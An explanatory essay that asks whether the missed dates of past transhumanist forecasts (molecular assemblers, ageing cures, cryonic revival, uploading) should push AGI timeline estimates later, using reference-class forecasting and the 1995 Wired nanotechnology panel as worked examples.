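# Using past transhumanist technology predictions to judge AGI timelines

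## The question and the ideas it rests on

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Since the 1980s, its supporters have argued about which technologies would do this and when, and many have predicted specific years. They hoped for molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing by machines that place individual molecules), medicine that defeats ageing, the revival of people preserved at death, and the copying of minds into computers. Many also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.

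As of December 2026 nobody has built a molecular assembler, halted human ageing, revived a frozen patient or uploaded a person. Sceptics about AI see this as a reason to doubt the people who now say AGI is near, because the transhumanists were wrong when they said that nanotechnology and the end of ageing were a few decades off.

The physicist Richard Jones makes a version of this argument in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* (Soft Machines), a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. The prevailing view at a transhumanist gathering Jones attended in San Francisco in 2005 was that engineers would soon build the nanotechnology Eric Drexler had described, and that material abundance, the end of old age and machines equal or superior to people would follow. Twenty years on, Jones sees "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version.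 Some current claims about AI have a very short horizon, which is the time between a prediction and the date it names. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that an AI system that can develop its own successor could exist within two years.

### Two arguments in one

The everyday version runs together two arguments that need different evidence. One is about accuracy:

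1. Transhumanists put dates on several technologies, and the dates that have come due have mostly passed without the technology.
2. Present AGI dates are predictions of the same kind.
3. If most past predictions of a kind were too early, a new one of that kind is probably too early as well.
4. So AGI will probably arrive later than the people predicting it say.

The other is about motive:

1. People who hope a technology will save them from death tend to predict that it will come in time to save them.
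2. Many people who say AGI is near hope that it will save them from death.
3. If someone would have named the same date whatever the evidence, the date is no guide to when the technology will come.
4. So these people's AGI dates deserve little or no weight.

Jones makes both arguments, and reports that Becker also traces the belief in salvation by technology to the fear of death. Kevin Kelly turned the first premise of the motive argument into a general rule, the Maes-Garreau law, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium.

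The accuracy argument is a reason to move the predicted date later, but the motive argument doesn't favor either a later or an earlier date. Suppose a man of fifty would have said "2045" however the research was going. He is then equally likely to say it whether or not AGI is coming by 2045, so the likelihood ratio of his prediction (how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false) is one. A listener should keep whatever estimate they had before he spoke, whether that was 2035 or 2100.

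The motive argument also has a weakness in its second premise, because some of the people who talk most about powerful AI expect it to kill them. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises Maciej Cegłowski's answer from his talk on superintelligence. He argues that the fear belongs to the same faith as the hope, a "nerd Apocalypse" that promises immortality and a God you build yourself. That may describe the mood of a subculture, but it does not explain why somebody who expects to die from AGI would want it early.

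### The technologies

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of manufacturing objects with machines that position individual molecules. The central machine, the molecular assembler, would build objects with atomic precision, including copies of itself. Drexler presented the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Most of what laboratories now call nanotechnology is not molecular nanotechnology in this sense. Jones, who argued in 2005 for a nanotechnology closer to biology, credits that approach with a covid vaccine, but the vaccine does not fulfill Drexler's forecast.

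Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing so that people live far beyond present limits. Its supporters often predict when we will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to average remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Becker quotes, has said that anyone who lives to 2029 will have the chance to live another 500 years.

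Cryonics, or biostasis, is the practice of preserving people after legal death, by cold or chemical fixation, in the hope of reviving them later. Robert Ettinger promoted it in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). According to Timelines' *Timeline of transhumanism*, James Bedford, a psychology professor, became the first frozen patient in 1967. Since people are already being preserved, the prediction that matters is the one about revival.

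Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running a working model of it on a computer. In the usual proposal, a scanner records the brain in enough detail to recover its network of neurons, software rebuilds that network using models of each type of neuron, and a powerful computer runs the resulting model. Transhumanists disagree about whether the result would be the same person, but predicting when the technology will arrive doesn't require settling that.

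AGI is the hardest of the five to define, and a predicted date can't be scored without knowing which event it refers to. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* sets out the usual scheme, in which narrow AI falls short of people, AGI matches them and superintelligence exceeds them, but definitions of a match differ. Jones thinks that a decade ago anyone discussing AGI would have assumed agency and some kind of consciousness. Becker finds a weaker working definition in Silicon Valley, a machine that can "reproduce any economically productive activity done by ...". According to PC Gamer, Kurzweil gives 2029 both for AGI and for "human-level intelligence", which he considers slightly different. Clark's two years refer to yet another event, an AI that builds its successor.

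### The people who made the predictions

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but an organised movement emerged only in the 1980s, much of it in California. Its liveliest branch in the 1990s was the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Max More and T.O. Morrow published the first issue of their magazine *Extropy* in 1988, in 50 copies. *The Extropian Creed* lists the magazine's subjects, including life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and uploading. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994.

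Members of this small circle still debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* covers a recent debate whose speakers included More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all figures from the Extropian years. Yudkowsky now regards advanced AI as a major threat to human existence, while others at the debate stressed the danger of not building it. Jones noticed dot-com millionaires, senior people from the military-industrial complex and the occasional congressman at the 2005 meeting, and thinks the same worldview now has far richer and more powerful followers.

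These people discussed the technologies together because all of them promised a way to avoid death, and because each could help achieve the others. They expected nanotechnology to repair the damage that freezing does to a body, which made cryonics look less hopeless. It would also supply the tiny robots that read a brain for uploading, and the medicine that keeps old people alive. Superhuman AI could then deliver all of these technologies at once. Kelly describes researchers around Pattie Maes at the MIT Media Lab who agreed that the first such AI would quickly work out how to upload a human mind. The goal was therefore to stay alive until somebody built it, with cryonics as the fallback for anyone who died first.

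If revival, uploading and much of life extension all depended on the assembler, its absence alone could have made all their predicted dates wrong. The failure of these four technologies to arrive is therefore not four independent pieces of evidence about their predictors' judgement, and may be little more informative than one failure.

### Forecasting from similar cases

The accuracy argument is an informal use of reference-class forecasting, which means forecasting a case from the record of similar past cases (the reference class) before considering its particular details. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for the US Defense Department's research agency, distinguishes between singular and distributional information. For a doctor estimating how long a patient will live, the singular information is the patient's age, health, medical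 history and other personal details, and the distributional information is the statistics on how long such patients live. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

A forecast based on the details and causes of the case itself is now called the inside view, and one based on the record of similar cases is called the outside view. The inside view tends to make plans look too easy, whatever the planner's character, because many things can go wrong even if each is unlikely. A building, for example, goes up on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. With ten independent hazards at one chance in ten each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%. Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy, and noted that it often appears even where planners are penalized for underestimating. So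 an AGI forecaster with no wish to live forever could still predict too early a date.

Their remedy keeps the expert's judgement but pulls it towards the average of the class, and pulls harder the worse such judgements have predicted outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type average 4,000. Suppose also that the publisher, shown two manuscripts, can say which will sell more 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that 80% into a rough correlation of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1) and keep only that share of the gap:

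4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

They offered the procedure as a suggestion, and said that nobody had yet tested it systematically.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a budgeting rule. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how a forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For British roads, the class held 172 completed projects, and 80% of them had overrun their budgets by 32% or less. A manager who will accept only a one-in-five risk of overrunning therefore adds 32% to the estimate for a new road, whatever its other details, so a motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million.

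Flyvbjerg attributes early underestimates to honest optimism and to what he calls strategic misrepresentation, where promoters shade the figures to win approval. Someone who hopes to outlive ageing may be prone to optimism, and a company raising money on a promise of AGI has a reason to misrepresent. Adjusting a forecast using the record of past outcomes corrects for both, without anyone having to work out the forecaster's motives. But someone who moves an AGI date later because past dates were too early, and then moves it again to allow for wishful thinking, may be correcting for the same error twice, since wishful thinking could be why the past dates were too early.

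Experience does not reliably fix the problem either. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) finds a mean cost overrun of 159% in its data on the Olympic Games, and overruns did not fall consistently over the decades.

### Projects that have not finished

Roads get built, and then somebody adds up the bill. Most of the technologies that transhumanists dated have produced no final figure at all.

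A story from Kahneman, retold by Flyvbjerg, shows why this is awkward. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how similar teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later. If the expert had looked only at finished curricula, the forecast of seven to ten years would have been accurate, but it would have left out the 40% chance of never finishing.

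Nobody can yet say which nanotechnology or uploading projects are slow and which will never succeed. If someone predicted in 1990 that assemblers would exist by 2010, that prediction is at least 16 years late as of December 2026, and the final error could be larger. An average of such figures therefore understates the true delay by an unknown amount. Other predictions, such as Kurzweil's for 2029, cannot have failed yet because their dates have not arrived. *Futurism's Track Record* gives some reason to expect lateness rather than failure. It reports an impression, formed by tracking down many old predictions rather than by a survey, that futurists judged what was feasible far better than elite opinion of their day did but were often too optimistic about when.

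Late construction projects also differ from missed technology predictions. A motorway has a client, a budget and a contractor who has built motorways before, whereas a date for the end of ageing is a guess about discoveries that no one knows how to bring about. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a problem with little or no distributional information.

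They did suggest comparing percentage overruns instead of development costs, which are hard to compare across unrelated technologies. Percentage overruns are easier to compare because they reflect how realistic planners are in general. The equivalent here is to ask how late unprecedented technologies tend to be relative to their predicted dates, instead of asking when AGI will arrive. Engineers estimating the cost of fusion power plants do something similar. They have no past fusion plants to use, so, as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) explains, they assemble a mixed class from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects.

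Forecasts based on a borrowed reference class stay near the average of past cases, so they will almost never predict an event outside everything previously observed, as AGI would be. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this limitation of their method. They replied that a fallible forecaster who wants to predict the few real exceptions must also predict many that never happen.

The Extropians debated this on their e-mail list in October 2005, when the economist Robin Hanson started the thread *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) and More contributed his own commentary on Kahneman's work. Yudkowsky objected that no past situations were similar enough to AI to support an outside view of when it would arrive. He was no less critical of the alternative, writing that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed". Hanson replied that one could collect cases in which someone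 had predicted an event unlike anything before it, then count how many of the events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered that where no reference class is obvious, a forecaster cannot make one up and call the result an outside view, because the answer already in mind will bias the choice of cases.

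## Choosing which past predictions to compare with

Yudkowsky's warning about made-up reference classes applies to comparing AGI with nanotechnology, because AGI resembles many things. People predicted when it would arrive before anyone had built it, as they did with fusion power. It is also a favourite subject of certain forecasters, a common hope among transhumanists, and something that might save the people predicting it from death. Each description picks out a different set of past predictions, with a different record of accuracy.

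### Four ways to group the predictions

Grouping by technology puts AGI among ambitious machines such as fusion plants, moon rockets and molecular assemblers. The argument for this grouping is that machines mostly arrive late for technical reasons, regardless of who predicted them. The class should include machines that nobody had built at the time of the prediction. If it included only machines that are still unbuilt, its success rate would be zero by definition. Including the moon rocket and the atomic bomb alongside the assembler gives a record of successes, long delays and machines that still don't exist. A forecaster using this record would probably move a predicted AGI date later but would have no reason to dismiss the prediction.

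The period the predictions come from also matters. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, summarising Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, says that predictions from the decades around 1900 were far more accurate than those from 1950 to 1970.

Grouping by forecaster means checking how accurate one person's earlier predictions were. People carry habits such as overconfidence from one subject to the next, so this is the natural choice for someone deciding how much to trust a particular forecaster. But few people have predicted dates for enough technologies to have an informative record.

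We could group predictions by community and treat those made by transhumanists as one class. The transhumanists read the same books and shared assumptions about how fast engineering moves, and some of them still influence AGI forecasts. Their poor record is a reason to give much less weight to AGI dates from the same circle, but not to dates from a machine-learning researcher who has never heard of the Extropians.

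Grouping by motive puts together predictions of technologies that would save the predictor from death. This grouping fits the motive argument best, but it includes religious prophecies of rescue as easily as predictions about cryonics. It also requires the forecaster to know what other people privately hope for.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Say that 60% of men his age live that long, compared with 40% of the smokers and 75% of the marathon runners. Hans Reichenbach, who discussed the problem in 1949, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That doesn't help here, because smokers and marathon runners are both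 narrower classes than men of 60, neither contains the other, and the insurer has hardly any records of marathon runners who smoke.

Many philosophers saw this as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that a probability is how often something happens within a class. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival theories face versions of the same problem, including some that treat a probability as a degree of belief. He thinks the remaining theories avoid it by giving no guidance about what to believe or do. He proposes that a probability is always the probability of one thing *given* another. The man has a 40% chance given that he smokes and a 75% chance given that he runs, but no probability independent of such conditions. Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, since the insurer still has to decide which number to use.

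A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore both be right about AGI, because the sceptic estimates the chance that it arrives by 2035 given that transhumanists predicted it, while the enthusiast estimates that chance given that it is a machine with heavy investment behind it. Their disagreement is about which estimate to act on.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish finding one individual's probability from making predictions about many individuals at once. They argue that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for many individuals but cannot solve it for one. Insurers have many customers, but the first arrival of AGI is a single case, so by their argument these tools cannot solve the problem for AGI timelines.

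### Reference class tennis

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side chooses the reference class that supports its own conclusion. One of the three participants he described was taw, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, who had grouped the singularity (for Yudkowsky, an explosive growth in machine intelligence) with beliefs in the coming of a new world and given such beliefs a success rate of 0%.

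Hanson grouped AGI with past jumps in the speed of growth. By his estimates, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Extrapolating from this pattern, he expected the next economy to double every week or two.

If he had to choose a reference class, Yudkowsky would include only the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. Anyone who expected business as usual before either of those would have looked "pathetically overconservative". He noted that whatever happens with AI, someone who chose a reference class will be able to say afterwards that it was obviously like their examples.

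Yudkowsky still accepted some reference classes. Students who expect to finish an essay ten days before the deadline tend to finish one day before it, and he was happy to bet that the next essay would go the same way, because it is as similar to past essays as they are to each other. The four transhumanist technologies do badly on this test because they resemble one another more than any of them resembles AGI. Assemblers, revival, uploading and a cure for ageing all require control over matter or living tissue at a very fine scale, whereas AGI is mostly software.

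Hanson replied that the inside and outside views differ in degree. An outside view relies on surface features that people already know are useful, and an inside view relies on longer chains of reasoning about internal workings. He suggested that both sides state which abstractions they are using, what those leave out, and how well they have worked for other forecasters. This is good advice for the AGI dispute, where people often name a reference class without defending it.

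The comments on Stuart Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a LessWrong post analysing a database of dated AI forecasts, show how quickly reference classes multiply. One commenter decided to treat all such forecasts as noise, then looked for predictions that people had expected to come true within about fifty years and had kept making, unchanged, for decades. The commenter found only the Rapture and other religious end-times as obvious examples. Another commenter called this reference class tennis and asked why AI didn't belong with space travel, energy or neuroscience. The first replied that AI didn't fit there because predictions of space flight had converged during the 1940s and 1950s as engineers developed rockets.

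The first commenter's reference class is flawed because it leaves out most successes. People can keep making the same prediction for decades only if it hasn't come true. The commenter seems to have partly recognized this, and asked for examples that had come true.

Another commenter listed fusion, space colonies and widespread video calls as failed predictions, and someone asked about Skype. Video calls are routine by 2026, so at least one of the listed failures was only late. A third commenter said that fusion is always 30 to 50 years away and that people were now predicting "magical" nanotechnology in 30 to 50 years. He grouped both with AGI and space travel as "cornucopian" predictions, which promise abundance. Someone replied that electricity, mass production, artificial fertiliser and recorded sound had also promised abundance and delivered it.

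The commenter who objected to the Rapture comparison thought a bad record should instead lead forecasters to widen their range of possible dates in both directions. That is right if past predictions missed in both directions. If nearly all the misses were too early, forecasters should also move the middle of the range later.

### What people mean by the outside view

Sceptics often claim to take the outside view of AGI without having a list of cases. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed what he had heard people call the outside view. Besides reference-class forecasting, the list included extending a trend, deferring to a crowd of experts, averaging several methods, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He made a similar list for the inside view, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both. He guessed that only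 about 20% of uses of “outside view” involved a reference class.

He complains that the other methods get undeserved credit from the experiments and field data that support reference-class forecasting. In one of his examples, someone notices that people who take AI seriously tend to expect it soon, and so adds some years to their own estimate. That person has picked the number of years by intuition and ignored any bias in the other direction. Someone who adds a decade to an AGI date "because the transhumanists were wrong" is doing the same thing.

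Kokotajlo wants people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they are using. He reserves the word "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or weak similarities, which he thinks can still be useful. By that standard, comparing AGI with four other technologies is an analogy until somebody gathers the individual predictions. A critical reviewer on LessWrong thought a permanent ban on the phrase went too far, since people misuse plenty of good words. Another reader still found it helpful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. Even if both objections are right, a sceptic should still be able to say which cases they have in mind.

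### Judging a forecaster by earlier forecasts

The best-known attempt to group predictions by forecaster concerns Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) asked how much weight to give Yudkowsky's near-certainty that misaligned AI will kill everyone. Garfinkel concluded that it deserves no more weight than the view of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

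Two of Garfinkel's examples are dated predictions that failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. He believed Drexler's estimate at the time was 2013. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The other examples concern arguments that Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky held too confidently. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, for example, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement setting off an intelligence explosion with little computing power.

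Critics objected that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology prediction and has since disowned his writing from those years. One compared it to digging up a school essay. The 2001 passage also called its date "only a guess" that depended on funding. Garfinkel, who had mentioned Yudkowsky's age in the essay, replied that schoolchildren don't usually found an organisation to deal with the dangers they write about. Another commenter defended the essay, saying that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. That seems right for judging a track record, though forecasters deserve more trust if they have worked out what went wrong.

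The complaint about selection is harder to answer. Garfinkel described his examples as "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He later said he had been reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and wrote down the first cases that came to mind. A critic claimed to be able to write a more damaging list about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the charitable movement where the argument took place. Nobody can tell whether Yudkowsky's record is unusually bad without comparable lists for other people.

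The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection. He argued that most people without embarrassing predictions have never made a big claim, and that anyone breaking new ground will have a mixed track record. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually accurate probabilities. Garfinkel's distinction matters more for AGI dates, because a person can be the first to see that a technology is possible and still be wrong by decades about when it will arrive.

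That leaves two failed dates, both too early, which a critic collected from Yudkowsky's predictions as a young man. They are a reason for some caution about dates from Yudkowsky, who now thinks that naming particular years harms clear thinking, but they are very little evidence about anyone else. The nanotechnology prediction is also hard to classify by motive. Yudkowsky expected the machines to kill him, but he hoped that AI would arrive first and prevent it, so a critic could still, with some effort, attribute the prediction to hope.

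### Why short dates dominate the record

A commenter under Armstrong's post suggested separating predictions people volunteered from those they were asked for, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it. For example, suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expect a technology within twenty years, and the other 80 expect it much later or never. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second publish predictions, the record will contain ten short predictions and eight others. Short predictions then make up 56% of the record, although only 20% of the researchers expected the technology that soon.

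Vague and negative predictions disappear in another way, because they give no date to plot. Armstrong found no AI prediction from before the 1990s with a horizon of more than fifty years, and explained that pessimists of the time tended to call AI impossible instead of giving a date. Short-range predictions are also overrepresented among those we can check, because they come due first. A prediction made in 1995 for 2015 has already failed or succeeded, while one for 2095 is not yet due. People also remember a confident date that went badly wrong better than a cautious paragraph about the coming century.

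The record is still useful if the predictions being compared were selected in the same way. We can fairly compare AGI dates that enthusiasts publish today with dates that earlier enthusiasts published, because both groups chose to publish. But we shouldn't apply the discount from that comparison to the median answer in a survey, because surveys also include researchers who don't publish predictions. The best comparison for a survey is an older survey, such as the 1995 expert panel on nanotechnology.

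### When one delay causes several misses

The transhumanist technologies depended on the assembler, and many forecasters expected AI to provide it. Yudkowsky's institute began by trying to build AGI because its founders thought only a superintelligence could manage the dangers of nanotechnology. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI improving for some years, developing nanotechnology, and only then transforming the economy.

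The researchers around Pattie Maes expected AI to invent uploading as well. On that view, there is no uploading in 2026 because there is no superhuman AI. Missed dates for AI count against new AI dates, but adding the missed dates for uploading and nanotechnology as further evidence counts AI's delay two more times.

The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose that well-judged dates pass without the technology half the time, and that dates from a habitually over-optimistic group do so 90% of the time. One miss then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 in favour of habitual over-optimism. Four independent misses multiply to

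1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 10.5.

Someone who started at even odds would end up 91% sure that the group is habitually over-optimistic. If a single delay caused all four misses, the ratio stays at 1.8, and the same person should be only 64% sure.

The true figure is probably between those two, because only some of the predictions depended on AI. A chemist who expected ordinary research to produce an assembler made a separate prediction, and so did a biologist who expected drugs to slow ageing. To distinguish separate predictions from those that depended on AI, the person collecting them has to note what each forecaster thought would come first.

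### Rules to write down before collecting anything

One reader of *Futurism's Track Record* warned that without a systematic way of choosing past predictions, a study will drift towards people who were either right or spectacularly wrong. Researchers can avoid this by setting the selection rules before they choose any predictions. Because anyone scoring these technologies today will already know something about how they turned out, it helps to agree the rules with someone who expects the opposite answer. The following rules would do for the accuracy argument, and they group predictions mainly by technology.

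1. Include a prediction if it concerns a machine or medical treatment that nobody had demonstrated at the time, and if the forecaster expected it to change how most people live or how long they live. Keep AGI predictions in a separate list.
2. Choose the places to search in advance, such as every issue of a magazine or every answer to a survey, and take everything there that qualifies. Don't add famous examples from memory.
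3. Write down what would count as arrival, using the forecaster's own description. The LessWrong commenters couldn't agree whether flying cars had failed, because one meant any aircraft that is legal on a road and another meant something as safe and cheap as a car.
4. Require a year, a range or a phrase that converts to a year, and fix the conversion beforehand. Armstrong took the midpoint of a range. List "never" and "impossible" separately instead of throwing them away.
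5. Read the original passage, and include the date only if the forecaster offered it as a real expectation. A critic of transhumanist dates once quoted James Miller's book *Singularity Rising* on a singularity in 2045. Miller replied that the passage was a thought experiment about a magical scroll that foretells the future.
6. Enter each person once per technology, using the earliest date found, and note later revisions beneath it. Yudkowsky gave 2020 for superhuman AI in 1999 and had moved to about 2008 or 2010 by 2001, so a collector free to choose could make him look better or worse.
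7. Keep predictions that are not yet due, and count them as neither right nor wrong.
8. Note whether the forecaster volunteered the date or gave it in answer to a question, and what they thought had to happen first. Treat predictions that were waiting for the same missing technology as one cluster.
9. Record each forecaster's name and community, so that other people can regroup the list. If one grouping moves an AGI date by five years and another moves it by thirty, publish both figures.

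## Scoring dated predictions: molecular nanotechnology

A collector who follows the rules above already has the forecaster's name, the event, the year and any conditions. To score the prediction, they add the day the forecaster made it and how confident the forecaster was, and then do two subtractions:

horizon = year named − year of the prediction

minimum lateness = present year − year named

Minimum lateness applies only if the predicted year has passed without the event. Once the event happens, the year of arrival replaces the present year in the calculation, and the error is final. The error is negative if the technology arrived earlier than predicted.

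Molecular nanotechnology is good material for practice because several people dated the same machine, and most of the years they named have gone by.

### Five dates for the assembler

In August 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five researchers to date five milestones in nanotechnology, including the first molecular assembler and the first commercial product. They were the chemist Robert Birge, the materials scientist Donald Brenner, Eric Drexler, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, and Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize the next year for discovering a new form of carbon. Their dates for the assembler, from earliest to latest, were:

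| Panellist | Date for the assembler | Horizon (years) | Minimum lateness in 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley | 2000 | 5 | 26 |
| Birge | 2005 | 10 | 21 |
| Hall | 2010 | 15 | 16 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 20 | 11 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 30 | 1 |
| Mean | 2011 | 16 | 15 |

All five predictions were too early. Smalley, who became Drexler's best-known critic, was the most optimistic, while Drexler, who proposed the machine, was more cautious than three of the others.

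For every panellist, the horizon and the minimum lateness add up to 31, the number of years since 1995. The lateness column therefore adds no information about these five people beyond the dates they chose. Brenner's error is small so far, but it will be 35 years if the first assembler appears in 2060. Comparing the expected wait with the wait so far is more useful. The panel expected to wait 16 years on average, and 31 years have passed, nearly twice as long.

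A year alone also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Brenner may have thought an assembler was as likely to come before 2025 as after it, or that 2025 was the latest plausible date. The second view would be a much worse mistake.

### What would count as an assembler

Drexler uses "assembler" for a device that guides chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. He never said it could make everything. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the subject, quotes his statement in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

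Drexler's picture of the machine has changed, though. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded in 1986, describes how he moved from swarms of microscopic assemblers to a microwave-sized desktop machine that would turn pure chemicals into finished products. Advocates call this a nanofactory. A scorer who insisted on the swarms of 1986 would wrongly mark a working nanofactory as a failure. The nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix gives a definition that covers both designs in *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast* (2002). He describes an assembler as a programmable factory that places every atom or molecule according to plan and can build copies of itself.

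A looser definition changes the scores a good deal. Suppose an assembler is any artificial molecular machine that people can program to put molecules together in different ways. In 2017 the chemist David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule with a moving arm that could make any one of four products, depending on the instructions the chemists gave it. By that definition, the assembler arrived in 2017, so Smalley's prediction was 17 years too early, Drexler's was two years too early, and Brenner's was eight years too late. If the definition also includes natural machines, assemblers have existed for billions of years, because the ribosomes in living cells build proteins from genetic instructions.

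Few people would accept Leigh's molecule as the machine the *Wired* panel had in mind, since it can't copy itself or make anything large enough to see. But a scorer has to say in advance that such a molecule wouldn't count. The Foresight Institute set clear criteria in 1996 when it announced the Feynman Grand Prize, which offers $250,000 for building both a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre) and a computing device that adds two eight-bit numbers and fits inside a cube 50 nanometres across. The prize has no deadline, so it isn't a dated forecast, but judges would have little trouble deciding whether someone had won.

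"Commercial product" is harder to score than "assembler". By early 2011, according to the Foresight Institute, one project had counted 1,014 consumer products from 484 companies that their manufacturers described as nanotechnology. If the manufacturers' description is enough, a forecaster who predicted the first commercial product for 2010 was clearly right. But The New Atlantis contrasted such goods, such as stain-free "nano-pants", with the molecular manufacturing that American politicians believed they were paying for. If the product must come from a molecular factory, nobody has sold one yet and the same forecast is 16 years late. The stricter reading seems fairer on a list that begins with the assembler, but a defender of the panel could reasonably object that the question didn't specify it.

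### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Smalley's predicted date of 2000 is the oddest on the list because, six years after giving it, he argued in print that Drexler's assembler would never exist. Either he changed his mind or his prediction was about a different machine.

A 1997 interview suggests it was partly both. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Pescovitz asked Smalley when nanotechnology would take off, and Smalley answered that there was "no sensible way of telling right now". He then described two obstacles to a robot that picks up single atoms. Its fingers would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms and so could not be smaller than the atoms they handled. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would cling to them when the robot tried to let go. Ten or twenty neighbouring atoms take part in a typical reaction and each can move in three directions,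 so the robot might have to control sixty movements at once.

Yet Smalley thought there was a way around this. If the finger had a catalyst or an enzyme at its tip, he said, "then I think you can do it". He was more doubtful about the promise of endless abundance, which depended on assemblers being about a thousandth of a millimetre across, so that billions would fit in a coffee cup. If each one filled a cubic centimetre and placed one atom at a time, making anything would take years. So in 1997 Smalley believed in a kind of assembler, tipped with something like an enzyme and perhaps hopelessly slow, and this may be what he had predicted for 2000.

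By September 2001 Smalley was much less accommodating. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in *Scientific American*, he argued against Drexler's tiny robots, and the summary under the title gave "never" as the answer to how soon they would arrive. Drexler replied with an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003 with three more letters between the two men. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, the editor, Baum (2003), introduced the exchange as a dispute about whether such devices were physically possible.

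Drexler said that he had never proposed fingers for gripping single atoms. His machine would hold a small reactive molecule, whose atoms are already bonded together, and press it against a chosen spot on the object being built. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together, instead of the random motion in a liquid that ordinary chemistry relies on. Since molecules would meet only where the machine brought them together, most unwanted reactions would not occur.

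Smalley replied that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will usually produce the wrong reaction. To get the right one, many other atoms have to surround the pair and steer them, as the atoms in an enzyme do. But the enzymes he knew of worked in water, and a machine full of water could not make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. He allowed that some reactions might work in Drexler's dry machine, but expected the reliable ones to make "a very, very short list".

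Drexler's side had an answer to Smalley's claim that enzymes need water. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites experiments from 1984 onwards in which enzymes worked in organic solvents, and mentions a few enzymes that can act on vapours without any liquid. These results refute that claim, but they don't show that a diamond tool can reliably carry out a long list of reactions. Advocates had calculations for some of those reactions. Smalley wanted evidence that the calculations would hold for enough of them to build a machine, and only experiments could supply it.

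The two men were therefore arguing about different devices for part of the exchange and about the same one for the rest. Smalley's entry in the record should read 2000, with "never" beneath it as a later revision. "Never" has been right so far, though the passage of time can't confirm it. Drexler had closed his open letter with Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong, and Smalley had by then made both kinds of claim.

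### Conditions that fall off in the retelling

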